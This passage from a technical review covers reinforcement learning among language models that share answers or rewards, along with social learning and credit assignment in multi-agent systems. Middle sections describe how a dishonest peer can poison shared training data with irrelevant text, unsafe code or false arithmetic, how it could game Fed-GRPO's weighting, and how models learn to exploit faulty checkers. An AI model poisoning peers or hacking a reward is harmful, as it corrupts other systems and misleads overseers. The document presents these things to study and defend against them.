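When each model took six groups from its peers, average reward rose and fell sharply during training. The Gensyn team suggests two reasons. Good models get worse when they train mostly on the answers of worse ones, and the shared pool gets worse when everyone draws from it and few contribute. The second reason is plausible given the set-up. The eight models together answered 64 questions per round without sharing, but only 16 when each took six groups from peers. Each model drew those six groups from the 14 or fewer that its peers had supplied, so the models were training largely on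 the same few questions, and a bad batch could affect all of them at once.

The comparison with no sharing is not entirely fair. Before drawing from the pool, a sharing model discarded all groups whose answers had equal rewards, since these provide no learning signal. The baseline model trained on everything it produced, including such groups. Some of the 94% may therefore come from the filtering rather than from the peers' answers. A fairer baseline would let a lone model answer extra questions and discard the uninformative groups too, although it would have to write more answers than the sharing models did.

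A public trial gives some evidence that peers' answers help even without the filter. Thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers, using shared answers drawn at random. After about 175 rounds, models of the same 0.5-billion-parameter type did significantly better in the swarm than alone. A stronger 0.6-billion-parameter model did equally well either way.

### Three levels of sharing

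A model can also learn from a peer without training on all of its answers. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, from May 2026, compares three levels of sharing, all built on GRPO. In the main test, two Qwen models trained on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. One was a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was a general model with 1.7 billion. Each wrote five answers per problem.

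The models split text into tokens differently. One might split "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", and another into "alg" and "orithm". The system therefore passes answers on as text, and the receiver splits them into its own tokens. To compute importance weights, the system adds up the log-probabilities of the sender's tokens in each word and divides the total evenly among the receiver's tokens for that word.

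When the models pool answers, each one adds all of its peer's answers to its own group and trains on the whole group. The learner must compute its own probability for every token its peer wrote, which the study counts as one extra rollout. Without importance weights, the maths model's final accuracy fell from 69% to 58%, and the general model's dropped from a peak of about 54% to 46%. Even with the weights, pooling lowered the two models' average accuracy compared with training each model alone.

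A small example in the study shows how pooling without weights can make a model less accurate. Suppose the learner gives the correct answer a third of the time, a common wrong answer 65.7% of the time and a rare wrong answer 1% of the time. Its peer gives the rare wrong answer 98% of the time. Training on the peer's answers mostly teaches the learner to avoid a mistake it hardly ever makes. It also raises the learner's scores for its other answers in proportion to how often it gives them, so the common wrong answer gains most and the correct answer becomes less likely.

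*Pooling rewards.* Each model trains only on its own answers but compares their rewards with those of the whole pool. This requires no extra computation by the models and works even if they use different tokens. If all five of the learner's answers are wrong and two of its peer's five are correct, the pool's average reward is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so in the simplest version each of the learner's answers has an advantage of −0.5. The peer's correct answers affect the learner's training only through their rewards, not their content. In the experiments, accuracy stayed at or slightly above that of GRPO alone for most of training, and in larger pools the two curves largely overlapped.

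*Importing a success.* If all of the learner's answers to a problem are wrong and a peer has a correct one, the learner adds a term to its loss:

$$-\lambda \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^*$ is the peer's correct answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Minimising this term makes the answer more likely, whatever probability the learner gave it before. On all other problems, the learner trains with plain GRPO.

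| What the peer passes on | Extra cost, in rollouts | Accuracy compared with GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| All its answers | 1 | Lower on average |
| Its rewards | 0 | Equal or slightly higher |
| One correct answer where the learner had none | 0.0065 | 1.0 and 3.8 percentage points higher |

Importing successes adds little computation because it rarely happens. In a batch of 256 problems, each learner imported an answer for only six to nine. Both models failed on another 56 to 61, so neither could help the other there. A peer could help more often in a separate test on 500 problems, where it solved 21% to 26% of those a learner had missed, because each model had only one attempt per problem. With five attempts, a learner solves many of these problems itself.

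The gains are correspondingly small. GRPO alone raised the maths model's accuracy by 16.9 points and the general model's by 21.5. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the 1.0-point gain could be chance.

On everyday reasoning and science questions, a pair of models from the Llama and Ministral families gained 10 to 30 points on several tests. Part of this gain may come from formatting, because the checker accepted an answer only if it appeared inside a particular marker and matched the reference exactly. A model can learn the expected format from a peer without reasoning any better. The Gensyn team saw a similar effect and dropped a separate reward for correct formatting because the format spread through the swarm almost immediately.

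### Making pooled answers usable

Pooling answers may work better with more corrections. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, first confirmed that simple pooling does harm. They paired a model with 4 billion parameters with a version of it further trained to follow instructions. After training on pooled answers, the first model's average score on seven maths tests fell from 63.5% to 58.3%, and the second's fell from 78.9% to 69.1%.

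The method adjusts for differences in ability. If the learner solves 60% of problems and its peer solves 30%, the peer's rewards count double in the average that the learner has to beat. Otherwise the weaker peer would lower that average and make the learner's mediocre answers look good. The method also makes larger updates from a stronger peer's answers than from a weaker one's. It gives less weight to answers the learner would have been unlikely to write, and limits peers' influence more tightly towards the end of each training step.

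With these corrections, the two models reached 75.5% and 81.8%. Across three pairs of models, the average gain was 3.6 points over models that trained alone on twice as many answers. That baseline was not always the strongest, and the average gain over each model's best result alone was about 2.7 points. Five repeated runs with one pair gave consistent gains. In a test with three model families, each model gained between 1.6 and 1.9 points over training alone on three times as many answers.

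The weaker model was also useful to the stronger one. In a pair of models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 8.4% of problems.

In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from sharing answers. They capped the importance weights at 2 and dropped a peer's below-average answers if the learner would have been very unlikely to write them. A model can learn from a good answer however unusual it is, but it learns almost nothing from a bad answer it would never have written. Models that shared answers this way improved more slowly at first than models trained alone and ended at about the same accuracy on the school-level maths problems they trained on. The main benefit was that each model had to write only half of the answers.

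On harder problems from another test, the weaker partner usually gained and the stronger one usually lost. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47% instead of 41%, while its 3-billion-parameter partner scored 54% instead of 58%. One exception was a 3-billion-parameter coding model, which gained 11 points from a smaller partner.

The larger model did worse when each group contained answers from both models than when one model wrote the whole group. In a mixed group, an answer's advantage depends partly on how good the other model is. Zhang and colleagues' adjusted average addresses this problem.

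### What a dishonest peer can send

The experiments so far assumed that every model was honest. In an open network, a participant can send wrong answers and falsely claim they succeeded, copy other participants' answers, or hide harmful content in correct answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO is hard to poison if one organisation controls the whole process, because training uses no outside preference labels. This protection disappears when untrusted computers supply the answers.

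In local re-scoring, the receiver ignores the sender's reward and runs the checker itself, so a false claim can't make a wrong answer count as correct. In Gensyn's method, however, the sender also supplies the reference solution. A receiver that relies on that solution could reward wrong answers, so it needs its own copy or a way to compute one.

Copied answers pass the checker because they are correct, but they waste space in the pool and can make one way of solving a problem look more common than it is. Removing duplicates and limiting how much any one sender can contribute should reduce both effects. Importing successes already has such a limit, since a learner takes at most one peer answer per problem.

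Correct answers with harmful content are the hardest to stop. A typical checker tests only the format and the final result, and GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so when the result is right, the update also reinforces anything undesirable in the reasoning before it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four participants, one of which planted irrelevant text, false arithmetic, unsafe code or needless length in its answers. The honest models soon put the irrelevant text in nearly all of their answers and the unsafe code in more than half. When the attack targeted length, their answers more than doubled in length.

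Blagoev and colleagues then tested two defences. If all participants run the same model, a receiver can check whether that model could plausibly have produced each token. This check stopped the irrelevant text and the unsafe code but not the false arithmetic, because a small model may well make such mistakes without an attack. The check does not work between different models, because an honest peer's answer may also look improbable.

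The other defence adds a judge, a separate language model that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds something suspicious. The judge stopped the irrelevant text and the unsafe code completely. The false arithmetic spread at first, but the honest models unlearned it after about 50 rounds. Neither defence stopped needlessly long answers. The obvious remedy for those is a length limit.

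The judge also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of good solutions, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with irrelevant text, compared with 4% for the smaller judge. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the defences and tried to get around them.

Security also conflicts with learning. The larger model in *F-TIS* learned better when each group of answers came from one participant, but this gives a malicious participant control over everything the learner sees for that problem. In the poisoning tests, attacks that filled a whole group were nearly as effective when the malicious share was smaller, while attacks on mixed groups failed when that share was very low.

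### Aggregation that tolerates bad updates

Participants can also use federated learning, in which they keep their answers private and send a server only the changes they would make to the model's parameters. The server combines these updates into a new common model. Byzantine-robust aggregation limits the influence of Byzantine participants, a term from distributed computing for those that may behave in any way, whether through malice or malfunction.

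Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 to one parameter. The mean is 10.84, so a single participant determines the result. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters and picks the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

*BE-CTDE* (2026) points out that these methods assume most participants are honest and honest updates resemble each other. The second assumption often fails in multi-agent learning, where agents see different situations and may have different goals. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) raises the same problem for language models that exchange internal states while answering a question. An honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw evidence the others did not.

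Removing outliers can therefore remove what makes a peer useful. The same applies to shared answers, because if seven models fail on a problem and one solves it, the correct answer is the outlier. Blagoev and colleagues reject filtering out unusual rewards because a model depends on rare successes early in training.

GRPO makes it harder still to combine updates, even if every participant is honest. An advantage measures how good an answer was compared with others in its group, so updates from participants with different problems or abilities are not directly comparable. *FGRPO* (2026) argues that plain averaging is unreliable for this reason. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to participants whose rewards vary more, because groups with equal rewards provide no training signal. It reports results close to those of centralised training on several maths tasks. However, this weighting does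 not account for dishonesty, so a malicious participant could get half its answers wrong on purpose and receive the maximum weight.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that agents simpler than language models can agree on correct estimates of values and of the team's average reward, even if an attacker tampers with the links between them. The proof assumes that the estimates are linear functions of given features, and language models don't meet that assumption.

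*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) combines robust selection with local re-scoring. Each model scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer using the rest, so an unusual answer is kept if it scores well. The models do this while answering questions rather than during training. A training pool could apply the same rule, but how well it worked would depend on how good the scoring was.

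### When the checker is wrong

Participants usually all use the same checker, so if it accepts one model's wrong answer, that answer will also pass every peer's local re-scoring. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls such an acceptance a silent false positive, because nothing in the reward reveals the error. Learning to produce these answers is called reward hacking.

Importing a peer's successes may be especially vulnerable to checker errors, because it selects problems that the learner cannot solve. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. Fewer than 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong on a problem that the peer solves 60% of the time, but about a third will be wrong on a problem that it solves 2% of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in ordinary training can therefore leave a large share of the imported answers wrong.

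Even a few answers that exploit the checker may do harm when models train on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, describes an experiment in which six models first learned from recorded answers, 1.2% of which exploited the checker. Two of the six began to exploit it themselves within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without such records, two of eight models still learned to exploit the checker, but their true performance levelled off. The bad examples seem to have made the damage worse but not much more common, although the numbers are too small to be sure. The models learned from a fixed set of records, but a shared pool could spread such examples in the same way.

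*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows how reward hacking spreads from one problem to another within a single model. Hacking increased when the same trick worked on a wider range of problems, and this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. Tricks therefore spread between problems through shared parameters, and they could also spread between models that train on each other's answers.

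In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with the stronger of two checkers reduced reward hacking but did not end it. The stronger checker agreed with a panel of reference models on 92% of judgments, and the weaker one on 76% to 82%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that checking final results in maths and code does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

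An engineer can reduce the risk by testing the checker on many deliberately wrong answers before training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes. A checker that passes may still accept wrong answers of kinds the test didn't include. The engineer can also have a different checker examine a sample of the imported answers, since a trick that fools one checker may not fool another.

### Whether the models become alike

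Sharing answers is useful only as long as the models solve different problems. In the tests of mutual reinforcement learning, each of the two Qwen models solved about 65% of 500 problems, and at least one of them solved 74%. The models differed most on hard problems, where both solved only 48% of the problems that at least one solved, compared with 100% on easy problems.

Sharing answers may erode these differences. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) reviews evidence that models trained on their own or each other's output tend to converge, and that different models already give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Checking the answers doesn't prevent this, since it removes wrong answers but not repetitive ones.

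The direct evidence for language models concerns the variety within each model, measured by entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the experiments on the three levels of sharing, pooling answers lowered the stronger model's entropy, while pooling rewards left it almost unchanged. Importing successes kept entropy at or slightly above the level of GRPO alone, probably because importing affected so few problems.

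High entropy doesn't show that the models still differ from each other, because two identical models can both have high entropy. A more direct test is to compare which problems each model solves before and after training, both for models that share answers and for models that train separately. Models may come to solve more of the same problems because both have improved, so only an increase in overlap beyond that of the separately trained models would count against sharing.

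## Learning by watching others when their rewards are hidden

Agents can train on shared records or answers only if their peers send them. A competitor's robot or a human forklift driver will not send robot B a log, but B can still watch either one through its camera. In the earlier example, B saw A come back from the left aisle without its parcel.

B can use what it saw in three ways. It can imitate A by turning left too. It can infer A's goal, perhaps delivering parcels, and work out whether the left aisle would also help with its own goal. Or it can keep learning from its own rewards, treating A as a moving part of the environment, until it discovers that following A earns it more reward. Researchers call the third emergent social learning, because nobody programs the agent to copy.

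### Copying actions and inferring goals

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, makes the peer's recorded actions more likely under B's policy by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_B(a \mid h)$ over the demonstrations. The same term is used when a language model learns from a peer's correct answer. Behaviour cloning needs no rewards, but it does need the peer's actions and the observations behind them. If B has only camera footage of A, it must first translate what it sees into its own viewpoint and motor commands, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. A small error can also take the cloned policy into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it has little to guide it.

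To infer a goal, B works backwards from the behaviour to what would explain it. Suppose 5% of the places in the warehouse are delivery points, and robots stop on 80% of their visits to a delivery point but on only 4% of their visits elsewhere. If B sees A stop somewhere new, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{delivery point} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 0.51$$

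One sighting has raised the probability from 5% to 51%.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022), 682 people steered avatars around a virtual field, alone or in groups of two to six. Anyone inside a hidden, slowly moving circle earned a reward. Players saw everyone's movements but only their own reward. People playing alone scored 0.17 on average, and those in groups of six scored 0.23. Simulated players that copied a random peer stayed below 0.20 in groups of up to six, while those that copied only stationary peers scored above 0.20 in groups of three. In a follow-up with 28 people and computer-controlled avatars, people headed for stationary avatars mainly when they themselves were earning no reward.

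Inference can also help when peers want different things. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, describe each agent's reward as a weighted sum of features, $R_k(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w_k$. The features $\phi$ are the same for everyone, and the weights $w_k$ represent agent $k$'s goal. For each peer, the method learns $\psi_k(s,a)$, the discounted total of each feature that the peer can expect to collect after taking action $a$. B then applies its own weights and picks the action with the highest value under any of the policies it knows, including its own:

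$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{k}\; \psi_k(s,a)\cdot w_B$$

Suppose the two features are arriving at the north dock and arriving at the south dock. A's left turn has $\psi = (0.81, 0)$, and the right turn of a third robot, C, has $\psi = (0, 0.73)$. B has to deliver to the south dock, so its weights are $(0, 1)$. The left turn is worth 0 to B and the right turn is worth 0.73, so B follows C.

In a highway simulator, imitation learned fastest when the other cars had the learner's goal, but did very badly when their behaviour was irrelevant to that goal. The inference method did well in both cases and clearly outperformed the alternatives when the other drivers had mixed goals, though each result comes from only three runs. The method receives the peers' exact states and actions, which a camera would not supply. Because it assumes that every peer acts nearly optimally for some goal, it treats a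 consistent mistake as a preference.

A simpler option is for B to estimate A's reward as the reward B would have received in A's place. In Mohamed (2026), *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to others. Agents whose objectives also took these estimates into account learned to cooperate in three social dilemmas without seeing anyone else's reward. The estimate is less accurate the more A's goals differ from B's.

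### Why social learning does not arise by default

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard agents, which learn only from their own reward, usually don't learn to follow an expert even when doing so would increase that reward. B learns nothing from either of the two basic learning rules until it receives its first reward. When A makes a delivery, B's observations change but its reward doesn't, so training doesn't push B's network to represent what A did.

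Their remedy was an auxiliary task, a second objective that the network trains on alongside the reward. From its current observation and action, the agent predicts its next observation, and training reduces the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left| o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \right|$$

If A is in view, B can predict the next image well only by anticipating A's movement. Training on the prediction error adjusts layers that the policy also uses, so B learns to represent A's behaviour even while B's own reward is 0. The prediction task does not favour copying A, and B still learns from its own reward whether following A is worthwhile.

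The environment also had to penalize wrong guesses during exploration. In Goal Cycle, a grid game, agents have to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order that can differ between episodes. The first tile an agent visits always gives a reward of 1. Each later tile gives 1 if it is next in the order and −1.5 otherwise, so a random guess at the second tile loses 0.25 on average. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, agents did not come to rely on the experts.

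All the agents that trained alone, and all the standard agents that trained alongside experts, learned only to visit one tile and stop, for a return of 1. With the prediction task, agents outperformed the experts in most runs but failed completely in some. The successful agents had learned to wait while an expert tried out the tiles and took the penalties, then to follow once the order was clear. When the experts were imperfect, agents surpassed them in only one run in five.

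Rewards were partly visible in this game. Each agent turned from red to blue as it collected rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a learner could see who was doing well. Ndousse and colleagues chose this cue because people and animals prefer to copy successful individuals. A warehouse robot would need another sign of success, such as how often a peer comes back without its parcel.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to a version with four tiles and to two larger environments with walls and a single goal. The social learners did well by following experts that knew each new environment. Solo learners did poorly, and imitators did worse than the original experts they had copied, which could not find their way in two of the three environments. The social learners had learned to follow whichever agents knew the way, a skill that transferred better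 than the imitators' knowledge of how to move through the original game. Because an expert was present in every test, the results do not show that social learners find their way better alone.

Agents that always trained with experts gradually lost the ability to play alone. Ndousse and colleagues switched one such agent to training alone in 75% of episodes and with experts in the other 25%. It kept its solo skill, still followed experts when they were present, and played better alone than agents that had only trained alone. This result comes from a single training run.

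### Taking the expert away

To tell whether an agent has learned something from an expert or is merely following it, researchers can remove the expert partway through an episode. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, did this at Google DeepMind with a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle. They use the term cultural transmission for picking up knowledge from another agent and retaining it, and they measure it with this score:

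$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's result. The other terms are the agent's results when the expert is present for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$) or none of it ($A_{\text{solo}}$).

If the expert earns 20, an agent that can only follow earns 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions and scores 0.75. An agent that watches and then remembers earns 20, 20 and 0 and scores 1. An agent that ignores the expert scores 0, whether it earns nothing or solves the task perfectly alone, so a low score can mean that the agent has nothing left to learn. In one training run on a simple task, the score rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, and then fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to work out the order by itself.

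Two additions to training mattered most for watching and remembering. The agent had to predict where the expert was as an auxiliary task, and the expert vanished and reappeared at random during episodes. The agent also needed a memory, because its network weights stayed fixed during the tests. The expert was present for the first 900 steps of each test and then left for good. Agents that had trained with a vanishing expert kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps. Agents that had trained with a constantly present expert, much like those of Ndousse and colleagues, could not continue alone.

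Bhoopchand and colleagues also checked that the agent's information came from the expert. Every task had two equally good solutions, the same circuit in either direction, and the expert showed only one. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. An earlier, longer report on the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent scored 0.85 on unfamiliar four-goal tasks in which the expert was a recording of a human player. The recordings came from one member of the team, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent would learn from people in general.

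If the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed and remembered that too, and kept repeating it after the expert left even though it lost a point for each wrong goal. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to learn when not to follow one. It handled random errors better and remembered the right order until about 30% of the expert's movement was noise.

### An open world where watching made no difference

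*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested social learning in a much larger game modelled on Minecraft. Agents gather resources, make tools and fight off monsters, and can earn up to 22 achievements per episode. A new agent trained in the same world as experts, which it could see throughout each episode, only for the first 50 steps, or never. The table shows the new agent's average number of achievements in each case. The experts averaged 15.84.

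| Experts visible | Standard agent | With an auxiliary prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Never | 15.44 | not reported |

The transmission scores were −0.056 ± 0.083 for the standard agent and −0.010 ± 0.080 for the agent with the prediction task. (A caption in the paper swaps the two scores, but the averages confirm this order.) Neither score differs measurably from 0, so seeing the experts gave no detectable benefit.

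Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents were too rarely in view of each other. Agents in this game did not stay close on their own, and an agent learns nothing from predicting a peer's behaviour while the peer is off screen. When given a bonus for staying near each other, the agents did so but got less reward from the game itself. Being near others is evidently not enough, although the bonus also gave the agents a second objective that took time away from exploring and collecting resources.

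The scores suggest another explanation, that the learner had little to gain from watching the experts. An agent that never saw them already did almost as well as they did. If watching had brought the learner fully up to the experts' level in both conditions, its score would have been only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or about 0.025, which is less than a third of the margin of error. The experiment could therefore have detected a benefit only if the learner had clearly surpassed the experts. In Goal Cycle, solo learners failed almost completely, so they had much more to gain.

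The scores also measure different things, because Bhoopchand and colleagues tested one trained agent with and without an expert on unfamiliar tasks, while Ye and colleagues compared agents that had trained under different conditions. The open-world result is therefore weak evidence against social learning in general, but it does show that adding an expert and a prediction task doesn't guarantee a gain.

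Peers did help in another way. When four agents learned together, more than 90% of the crafting tables they used had been built by another agent, and an agent can benefit from a table without having seen its builder.

### When the peer is the wrong one to copy

Copying A misleads B if A is heading for another dock, fits through a gap that B cannot, or learned its route before someone blocked the aisle. B cannot see A's reward, but it can compare A's choices with its own experience.

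Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, do this for a learner that chooses repeatedly between the same few actions. The learner keeps an estimate $p(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ is best for it, and an estimate $\hat\pi_i(a)$ of how often peer $i$ has recently chosen $a$. Their rule for picking a peer amounts to choosing the one with the highest value of

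$$Z_i = \sum_a p(a)\,\hat\pi_i(a)^{1/c}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The value is high for peers that act consistently and favour actions the learner itself thinks are good. The learner rates itself in the same way and relies on its own judgment if it comes out on top.

Suppose $c = 0.5$ and B gives the left aisle a 60% chance of being best. A peer that goes left 90% of the time scores 0.49, one that goes right 90% of the time scores 0.33, and one that chooses at random scores 0.25. B's own record of going left 60% of the time scores 0.28, so B follows the first peer. If B's trials then lower its estimate for the left aisle to 5%, that peer's score drops to 0.05. By then B goes right 95% of the time and scores 0.86, so it trusts itself over the peer.

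In simulations with ten actions, this learner did about as well as a good solo learner when its only peer acted at random or always chose the worst action. A competing method that assumes everyone has the same task did poorly with those peers, but tended to do better when the peer always chose the best action. The safeguard is weakest at the start, when B has no experience and can't tell a consistently wrong peer from a consistently right one.

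### When everyone copies

Agents with the same goals and abilities can still mislead one another. In 1992, economists described how this happens and called it an information cascade. Suppose robots arrive one at a time at a junction where only one of two aisles is open. Each robot has a sensor that points to the open aisle 70% of the time. Each robot can also see which way earlier robots went, but not whether they got through.

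1. The first robot follows its sensor and goes left.
2. The second robot's sensor also points left, so it goes left. (If it had pointed right, the evidence would have been even, and we assume the robot would have trusted its own sensor.)
3. The third robot's sensor points right. The earlier choices reveal two readings for left against its one for right, so it goes left.
4. The fourth robot learns nothing from the third, which would have gone left whatever its sensor showed. It is in the same position and goes left too, as does every robot after it.

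The first two robots are both wrong in 9% of cases and both right in 49%. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore ends up in the wrong aisle with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many robots arrive. If the first 21 robots had ignored one another and the rest had followed the majority of those 21, the later robots would have been wrong only about 3% of the time.

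A cascade lasts only while results are hidden, because one visible failure would end it. Learning agents see their own rewards as well as others' actions, so a robot that reaches a dead end can try the other aisle next time. The greater danger for them is a route that works but is slow, because everyone who follows it is rewarded and nobody finds out that the other route is faster.

Copying may fail to help a group even when no one is misled for long. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of a changing environment. Suppose the right route earns 1, and finding it by exploration costs 0.3, so explorers earn 0.7. Copiers pay nothing and take the route of a random member of the previous generation, but the right route changes in 10% of generations. If a share $x$ of the group copies, a copier is right with probability

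$$q = 0.9\,\big[(1-x) + x\,q\big]$$

When copiers are rare, they earn 0.9, so more of the group starts copying. More of the copied routes then come from other copiers and are out of date. Once about 74% of the group copies, $q$ has fallen to 0.7 and copying no longer has an advantage. The group's average is then 0.7, the same as if everyone explored.

An engineer can avoid this outcome by fixing the share of copiers. With half the group copying, the average in this example is about 0.76. It falls back to 0.7 only if each agent can switch to whatever benefits it most.

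Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied in 1995 that Rogers's result holds only if the sole benefit of copying is avoiding the reward lost by exploring. Copying raises the average reward if it also makes exploration less wasteful or more accurate, for example because learners explore only when they need to. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a learner that copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. If everyone in the example did this and a failed trial lost no extra reward, only the 10% of generations with a change would need to explore, and the average would be 0.97. Reinforcement learning agents can apply this rule because they see their own rewards, but only if they still know how to explore.

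The most successful strategies in a 2010 computer tournament also relied heavily on copying, but Mirzaei and colleagues point out that copiers received noisy information about the payoffs of what they copied. Hawkins and colleagues warn that when payoffs are hidden, selective copying can stop helping or even do harm.

Copying can also raise the average if each generation improves on what it copied. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of agents to guess a long hidden sequence of digits. Each new agent could see the best agent of the previous generation, but less often as training went on, so it also had to explore. The second generation outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Part of this gain probably came from starting again with a fresh network, because resetting some layers of a single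 agent's network also helped. Combining resets with demonstrations worked better than either alone.

Cook and colleagues varied the accuracy of the demonstrator used in training, in a variant where agents had to learn a new sequence within one episode. Agents trained with very inaccurate demonstrators learned to ignore others, while those trained with very accurate ones relied too much on copying, and later generations then improved less.

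## Working out each agent's share of a team reward

An agent that learns by watching others can use its own reward to check whether what it copied works. In many teams, however, the agents share a single reward because the engineer can measure only their joint result, such as the number of parcels a fleet of robots delivers in an hour. Each robot then has to learn which of its own actions contributed to that result, a problem called credit assignment.

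### Why a team reward is noisy

Because a team reward includes everyone's results, it can reinforce B's wrong turn when a peer happens to succeed, as in the first warehouse example. Such errors average out over many runs if B's turn does not affect its peers, but this takes a long time in a large team.

Suppose each of $n$ robots turns left or right with equal probability. A left turn leads to one delivery and a right turn to none. One robot's deliveries have a variance of 0.25, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so once B has chosen its turn $a_B$, the team reward $G$ still varies because of the others:

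$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid a_B) = \frac{n-1}{4}$$

B compares the average team reward over $m$ runs in which it went left with the average over $m$ runs in which it went right. The true difference is 1, and the variance of B's estimate is $(n-1)/(2m)$. For the difference to be twice its standard error, B needs $m = 2(n-1)$ runs in each direction, which is 20 in a team of 11 and 200 in a team of 101. If B were rewarded only for its own deliveries, one run in each direction would be enough.

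Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a general bound on how much variance an agent's policy gradient gains when it uses the value of the team's joint action instead of the average value of the agent's own action. The bound is proportional to $n-1$, the number of peers. It also depends on how much the peers' choices matter, so peers whose actions hardly affect the result add little variance. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this fact and tries to leave out of each agent's update the peers that its actions do not affect.

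### Subtracting what the agent did not cause

B needs a reward that contains less noise but still favours the same actions. Suppose the engineer subtracts a term $b$ that depends only on the peers' actions $a_{-B}$. For any two actions $x$ and $y$ that B could take, the term cancels:

$$\big[G(x, a_{-B}) - b(a_{-B})\big] - \big[G(y, a_{-B}) - b(a_{-B})\big] = G(x, a_{-B}) - G(y, a_{-B})$$

B's actions therefore keep the same order, and the best one remains the best. Whatever B gains by switching actions, the team gains too.

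The engineer can now choose $b$ to remove as much of the peers' noise as possible. A natural choice is the result the team would have had if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$, such as standing still. This gives the difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

In the fleet above, the peers' deliveries appear in both terms and cancel. B gets 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, however many robots there are. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from 1999, applied the idea to 168 simulated people choosing which night to go to a bar. With so many people, the effect of any one choice on the team reward was hard to detect.

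Some noise usually remains because the value of B's action depends on what its peers do. If A is blocking the left aisle, B's left turn is worth nothing, and B's difference reward reflects that. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that an agent's reward cannot in general be both perfectly aligned with the team's reward and free of this noise.

In a task with many steps, a difference reward computed at each step subtracts a term that depends on the current state. B's earlier actions helped bring about that state, so the guarantee covers only B's current action. To cover the whole episode, an engineer has to compare complete returns.

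### Two robots at the same site

Suppose robots A and B each choose one of two sites to inspect. Inspecting site X is worth 10 to the team and inspecting site Y is worth 4, but a second robot at the same site adds nothing. The default action is to stay at home. The last column of the table gives the Shapley values, another way of dividing the credit.

| Where the robots go | Team reward | Difference rewards (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) |
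|---|---|---|---|
| Both to X | 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| A to X, B to Y | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| Both to Y | 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When both robots inspect X, either could have stayed at home without loss, so both get 0. If B moves to Y, its difference reward rises to 4, which is exactly what the team gains. The difference reward therefore teaches the robots to spread out. (If both move at once, they end up together at Y and the team gets only 4. Small random differences between the robots usually break such ties.)

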